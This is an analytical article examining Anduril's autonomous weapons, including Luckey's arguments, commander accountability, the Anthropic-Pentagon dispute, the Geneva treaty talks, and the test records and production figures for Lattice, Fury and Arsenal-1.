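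This is a good case for automatic defence, which the Pentagon's directive already restricts less, but a weaker one for attack. Jamming stops an operator from steering a drone, but not from choosing its target before launch. A missile sent to a fixed radar station or a particular bridge needs no further instructions. The weapon has to choose its own target only when the target moves or nobody has found it yet, as with a mobile missile launcher. The argument has force because those targets would matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan, but it applies to far fewer attacks than "remote control won't work" suggests.

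Luckey also says that it's too late to avoid autonomous weapons. Some missiles have searched for enemy radars for decades, the Aegis system on American destroyers can fire on targets by itself, and close-in guns shoot down incoming missiles. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, similarly describes weapons that can complete an attack on their own once a person has fired them. But these weapons have narrow tasks. An air-defence radar is nearly always military, and an object diving at a warship is rarely civilian. Their long use shows that people accept autonomy where mistakes are unlikely, which doesn't settle whether they should accept it for attacks on a road full of traffic.

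His last argument from necessity is that if America doesn't lead, authoritarian governments will, and they won't share its ethical concerns. That is a good reason to prepare for such weapons, and perhaps to build some. But it doesn't show that America needs the same weapons for every purpose, because the best defense against an enemy drone may be a jammer or a gun.

Very fast weapons on both sides may also start fights that neither government wants. In the Hoover interview, host Peter Robinson read a warning from former secretary of state Henry Kissinger that nobody can tell what will happen when AI fighters from both sides meet, and that the result could be "potentially total destructiveness". Luckey replied that Kissinger was probably thinking of chatbots, which behave unpredictably. He said Anduril can build "formally verifiable" software that responds the same way every time.

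Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. It works well for a rule such as "never fire outside this area", but it can't prove that a program will always recognise a fishing boat, because nobody can write a complete specification of how fishing boats look to a sensor. It also doesn't address Kissinger's worry about what happens when two systems meet. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs pushed the price of a biology book on Amazon above $23 million, because each set its price as a fixed multiple of the other's. Both programs were predictable, but neither seller knew the other's rule. Two air forces wouldn't know each other's rules either, and they would have less time to notice a problem.

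### Who answers for the attack?

Schimpf says that the commander who employs a weapon is accountable for its effects. Armies already work this way with artillery, whose gunners often can't see where their shells land. In Brose's version, the commander sets the machine's limits beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) examines a more formal way to do this, in which a person authorises a machine's future actions through a kind of contract. This approach is for operations that are too fast or too slow for a human to supervise.

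However, a commander can be formally responsible for a weapon without having much control over it. Suppose one operator supervises 40 drones, and each finds a possible target every 20 minutes. The operator gets two requests a minute and has 30 seconds to study each one, with no breaks. The operator still approves every attack, but after an hour or two may approve whatever the software recommends. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* argues that people should worry less about fully independent killer robots and more about this gradual loss of control over weapons that humans supposedly supervise.

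*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) describes a related temptation, in which confidence scores and approval procedures can give leaders "moral insulation", so that killing feels like something the system authorised rather than something they did. The paper opposes banning military AI and, in a position close to Schimpf's, calls for commanders to reassert their responsibility openly. But that responsibility means little unless a commander understands when the weapon fails. If the software is proprietary, the people who understand it best may work for Anduril, which is outside the chain of command. In their replies, none of Anduril's leaders says how many weapons one person can supervise before the responsibility becomes a formality.

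### Who should set the limits?

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it didn't intend to do either, but it insisted on access "for all lawful purposes" (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*). Anthropic objected that the proposed contract would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will" (Fortune, 2026). When Anthropic continued to refuse, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which could force other military contractors to stop working with it.

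Luckey sided with the Pentagon. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that these decisions must stay "in the hands of the people", through their elected government. In his view, a defence company that sets limits beyond the law wants a "corporatocracy" in which executives control foreign policy. He also has a practical objection, reported in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), that if every supplier writes its own rules, officers planning an operation have to check it against five different companies' restrictions.

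The practical objection is good, particularly in wartime. But Luckey also told Axios that somebody more tactful could probably have got terms equivalent to Anthropic's policies, and OpenAI says its Pentagon contract includes the same safeguards. If the Pentagon can accept such limits from a company that negotiates politely, the limits can't be much of a threat to democracy.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* describes an ordinary disagreement between a buyer and a seller, in which the military decides what it wants to buy and companies decide what they are willing to sell. On this view, the Pentagon could have turned to OpenAI or xAI, which were both willing to sell. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) offers a democratic argument on Anthropic's side. It presents a human in the kill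 chain as a partial protection for democracy, because a soldier can refuse an unlawful order that a machine would carry out if its software allowed.

Luckey's appeal to the people would be stronger if their representatives in Congress had voted on the limits for these weapons. The limits are set by a Pentagon directive, which the executive branch can rewrite without such a vote. Luckey's role in Project Meridian also gives him, as a company executive, a way to influence policy.

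The courts have split over the Pentagon's response. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation of Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's views. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that restricted AI models might shut down during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. The rulings concern how the government may treat a company that sets limits, so they don't settle whether the limits are wise.

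Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Luckey partly agrees about chatbots, since he told the Hoover Institution that the AI in a fighter jet is radically different from the kind that hallucinates.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments could also set limits together. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects people can't adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons could attack only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. The treaty would also limit where and for how long they operate, and require that a person be able to step in. Under these rules, Luckey's mine might be legal in an area without civilians, but the "robotic sentries" in his Taiwan scenario would be illegal if they fired at soldiers on their own.

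On 21 November 2026, countries meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They didn't decide whether it would be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks take place under a weapons convention with 128 members that decides by consensus, so any member can block the text.

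Even countries that want a treaty would have trouble checking that others obey it. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone needs a person's approval before it fires may depend on one software setting, which its owner could change in minutes after the inspectors leave. Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, which is buying Fury, supports arms control only if it is "meaningful and enforceable" (Kendall, 2026, *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*).

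## What have Lattice, Fury and Arsenal-1 shown so far?

How much a commander can safely leave to a machine depends on how well the machine works. Anduril's Lattice software has been in use for years, while its Fury jet and Arsenal-1 factory are much newer.

### How Lattice handles a detection

When a man walks past one of Anduril's border surveillance towers at night, the tower's radar detects movement. A single radar return could be noise, so the software waits for more and combines them into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and direction. A camera turns towards the object, and an image-recognition program classifies it as a person, a vehicle or an animal. If it's a person, the system alerts a Border Patrol agent, who looks at the picture and decides whether to send anyone. The tower also stores each detection separately so that agents can replay it later, according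 to records published by EFF, a digital-rights group.

Combining several sensors is harder. If two radars each report an aircraft in slightly different places, the software has to work out whether there is one aircraft or two. Counting one aircraft twice wastes a missile, and merging two into one may let the second through.

The last step in a military operation is to give a machine a task, as an operator did when Fury fired its first missile in July 2026. According to Anduril's account, quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), Lattice received a target track, the operator told the aircraft to attack the target, and the aircraft fired.

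If detection, tracking, classification, the alert and the human response each work 95 percent of the time, the whole chain works only 77 percent of the time. Better image recognition can't help if nobody answers the alert.

### Deaths near the border towers

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has deployed more than 350 of Anduril's standard towers. In December 2025 it ordered more than 200 longer-range towers for $363 million, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*.

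For MIT Technology Review's *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*, O'Donnell and Guo (2026) investigated how well the towers work. They compared the positions of nearly 600 towers, made by Anduril and other companies, with nearly 4,000 places where people had found human remains. More than 1,050 people died within range of a tower between 2015 and early 2026, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). More than 110 of them died within range of towers that Anduril has built since 2021. One was José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico within range of three Anduril towers in April 2024. Landfill workers spotted him before the Border Patrol did, and he died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower.

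Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers once it receives them, and that a death nearby doesn't mean a tower missed anyone. The second point is correct, because a tower may have raised an alert that no agent answered. Agents told the reporters that they were too short-staffed to respond. But agents and officials also described detection failures, including towers that missed crossings and algorithms that mistook groups of people for cattle. A count of deaths can't separate these causes, and calculating a miss rate would also require the number of people the towers detected.

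CBP could probably find out more by replaying the stored events from the hours before each death, if it has kept them, to see whether the tower detected the person and how it classified them. The reporters' sources said the agency has never audited the deaths near its towers, although it has been able to since at least 2015, according to *Media Monitor*.

### The drone boats and the Army's memo

In May 2025 the Navy used Lattice to help direct a fleet of drone boats in an exercise off California. More than a dozen boats stopped responding to commands and sat idle, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). Sailors warned afterwards that such failures could lead to deaths.

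Stopping is a sensible default for a boat that can't carry out its orders, though less so in a shipping lane or under fire. It is more worrying that so many boats stopped together. If the thousand small craft that Brose wants ran the same software, a single bug or successful cyberattack could stop many of them at once.

In a September 2025 memo, the Army's chief technology officer rated a prototype command network that Anduril was building with Palantir, Microsoft and other partners as very high risk. According to the memo, the Army couldn't control which users saw what, see what they were doing, or verify that the software was secure. The Army later said that its review had helped it find and fix the weaknesses. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot.

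Both replies are plausible, since the network was only a few months old and security reviews are meant to find holes. An outsider would need to see a second review to know whether the fixes worked. Six months later the Army signed the enterprise agreement that covers Lattice, so it evidently didn't consider the problems disqualifying.

### How fast was Fury?

Anduril acquired Fury in September 2023 by buying Blue Force Technologies, which had designed the aircraft to play the enemy in air-combat training. Anduril immediately repurposed it for combat, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*.

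| Step | Date | Months since purchase | Months since selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril buys Fury's designer | September 2023 | 0 | – |
| Air Force selects Fury for prototyping | April 2024 | 7 | 0 |
| First flight | 31 October 2025 | 25 | 18 |
| Production contract | 17 June 2026 | 33 | 26 |
| Anduril finishes the first Ohio-built aircraft | 27 July 2026 | 34 | 27 |
| Press reports flights with F-35s | 14 September 2026 | 36 | 29 |

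Schimpf has promised production at scale within 18 to 24 months. If that period began when the Air Force selected Fury, the deadline was April 2026, and the first aircraft from Ohio came three months late. If it began with the purchase, the deadline passed before Fury had flown. Even then, one aircraft isn't production at scale. But Fury's development was still quick for a combat jet, and the Air Force awarded the production contract four months ahead of its own schedule.

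General Atomics, which has built military drones since the 1990s, was about as quick as Anduril. The Air Force selected it for the same programme in April 2024. Its YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, two months before Fury, and it won its production contract on the same day as Anduril. Much of the speed therefore probably came from how the Air Force ran the programme. It paid two firms to build competing prototypes. Before awarding production contracts, it invited all five original bidders to compete again, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. This is close to the "bake-offs" that Schimpf asked Congress for in 2023. The programme is therefore stronger evidence for Anduril's advice on how to buy weapons than for the idea that a new kind of company builds them faster.

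General Atomics is a drone specialist that says it invested in this work for years, so it may not be representative of the big prime contractors. Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Northrop Grumman all lost in 2024, and nobody knows how fast they would have been. Competing with Anduril may also have made General Atomics work faster. And it's impressive that Anduril, such a young company, kept pace with one that had been building drones for decades.

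Anduril's reason for flying later was that it wanted Fury to fly semi-autonomously from the start, which it said would let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing (Losey, 2025, *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*). That may have worked, since Fury was the first of the two to fire a missile. General Atomics was planning its own missile test for later in 2026. One of its prototypes had crashed shortly after take-off in April, which stopped its test flights for about six weeks while it fixed the software.

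### Who flies it?

Anduril builds Fury but may not supply its mission autonomy, the software that decides how the aircraft carries out its task. The Air Force buys the aircraft and the software separately, and it has tested Fury with software from another company, Shield AI. In June 2026 it put six firms in a pool of possible software suppliers and funded three of them, Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, for a six-month contest. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, a second six-month round will follow, and the service plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. That supplier will get its full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

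All six firms must follow a government-owned standard for connecting software to aircraft. The standard lets the Air Force move one company's software to another company's jet. During testing, companies passed control of an aircraft from one program to another in flight, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026). The standard does more to prevent lock-in than anything in the Army's announcement of its Lattice agreement. It also means Fury could sell well even if the Air Force chooses another company's software over Anduril's.

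Losey's *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests* (2025) reported that Fury flew semi-autonomously on its first flight. In the spring of 2026 an Air Force unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, operated it from a laptop, without a control stick. Particle News' *Air Force Warfighters Run End-to-End Tests of Anduril’s YFQ-44A at Edwards* reported that the operators loaded a mission plan, started the jet's autonomous taxi and take-off, and gave it new tasks in the air. A few maintainers with several days' training kept it flying every day.

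The same was true of the missile test in July. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon, and quotes a general as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters." So a person orders the attack and the machine handles the steps that follow. Under the Pentagon's definitions that is semi-autonomous, because the operator chose the target. The Air Force has not reported Fury choosing a target for itself, so the tests so far provide little evidence about the kind of weapon Luckey defends.

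They also show little about whether Fury can shoot anything down. The missile was inert and the target existed only on computers, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Two other uncrewed jets, Turkey's Kizilelma and Boeing's Ghost Bat, each hit a real target drone with a missile in December 2025.

Fury has since flown in formation with F-35s, and Anduril has checked that several air-to-ground weapons fit it, according to *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury Expands Its Weapons Options With Air-to-Ground Munitions* (D'Urso, 2026). Working with a fighter is harder than flying beside one, and according to *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026), Anduril was still preparing in mid-September to demonstrate real teamwork between the two. Trevithick's publication, TWZ, has also reported that an F-22 pilot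 controlled a Fury from the cockpit for the first time, which is closer to the job the Air Force is buying it for.

### Arsenal-1's first year

When Anduril chose the Ohio site in January 2025, it promised a 5-million-square-foot factory that would make tens of thousands of autonomous systems a year. It also promised about 4,000 jobs by 2035. JobsOhio, the state's economic development corporation, gave Anduril a $310 million grant, according to *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (Shillcock, 2026).

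The first Fury came off the line 18 months after the announcement, which is fast for a new aircraft factory. But the factory is still a small part of what Anduril promised. Production began in a building of about 775,000 square feet, or 16 percent of the planned space. J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026) reported that the company said in October 2026 it had more than 300 employees there. That is about 8 percent of the promised jobs.

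Ryan (2026) reports in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that the Fury line has a stated capacity of 150 aircraft a year and that its first aircraft took 126 days to build. If those days were consecutive, Anduril started work in late March, almost three months before it had a production contract. This fits its claim that it builds with its own money before it has orders.

To reach 150 aircraft a year, Anduril would have to finish one every two and a half days. If each still took 126 days, it would need to have about 52 under construction at once. The build time should fall with practice, since the first aircraft on a new line usually takes the longest. But one aircraft isn't enough to tell how quickly it will fall, or whether suppliers can deliver 150 engines a year.

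Anduril's Ohio line will probably run well below capacity until the Air Force or foreign governments order more CCAs. The Air Force plans to buy just over 150 by the end of the decade, from Anduril and General Atomics together. At full speed, the Ohio line could build all of them in about a year. The Air Force eventually wants around 1,000 CCAs of various types.

To make the tens of thousands of systems it has promised, Anduril will have to rely on smaller products. Even 150 Furies a year would be only 1.5 percent of 10,000. Anduril also plans to make cruise missiles and drone interceptors at the factory, and these could raise the count quickly because each takes much less work. It already makes some simpler products at a steady rate, including more than 15 of the new border towers a month, according to Defense Daily.

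Fury itself is cheap only beside a crewed fighter. The Air Force keeps the exact price secret but says that each CCA costs no more than about a third as much as an F-35, or roughly $30 million. At that price, losing one costs as much as losing 22 of the JASSM-ER missiles that Brose considers too expensive. (Fury can come back and fly again, which a missile can't.)

### Failures in tests and in Ukraine

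The Wall Street Journal also reported several failures of Anduril's hardware. In the summer of 2025 a mechanical problem damaged a Fury's engine during a ground test. In August a test of Anvil, a drone that rams other drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. In November two Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests in Florida.

Soldiers in Ukraine had already found that Altius drones crashed and missed their targets, and they reportedly stopped using them in 2024. Luckey has claimed that Anduril's weapons succeeded in combat there. Both accounts could be true if the drones worked until Russian jamming improved, or if Luckey was describing other units or products. To check, you would need to know how many drones each unit launched, how many reached the target area and how many hit something.

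The Journal took its headline, "We do fail … a lot", from Anduril's reply. The company says it tests constantly and expects failures, because they show engineers what to fix, and that these incidents don't reveal fundamental flaws. This is a good defence of a damaged engine or a crash on a test range, where a failure costs money and teaches something. It is much weaker for Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the drones in combat. The Navy exercise falls in between, because it was a test but there were sailors on the water.

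Judging the defence requires the number of flights as well as a list of accidents, because two crashes in ten flights would be terrible but two in 200 might be fine for a cheap drone. To be 95 percent confident that a drone fails on fewer than 5 percent of flights, testers need about 59 flights in a row without a failure. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, they need about 300. The flights also have to include jamming, bad weather and crews who didn't design the drone.

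All of these flights should use the same version, which is awkward for a company that improves its products quickly. After a major change to the software or the airframe, earlier flights are weaker evidence of how the new version will perform. So Anduril may have tested Altius hundreds of times and still know fairly little about the version that soldiers receive. The most useful figures would be the failure rate for each version, how often a fault came back after engineers thought they had fixed it, and how many failures endangered people rather than just the drone. The same figures from General Atomics, an older rival, would show whether Anduril fails more often or just discusses its failures more.
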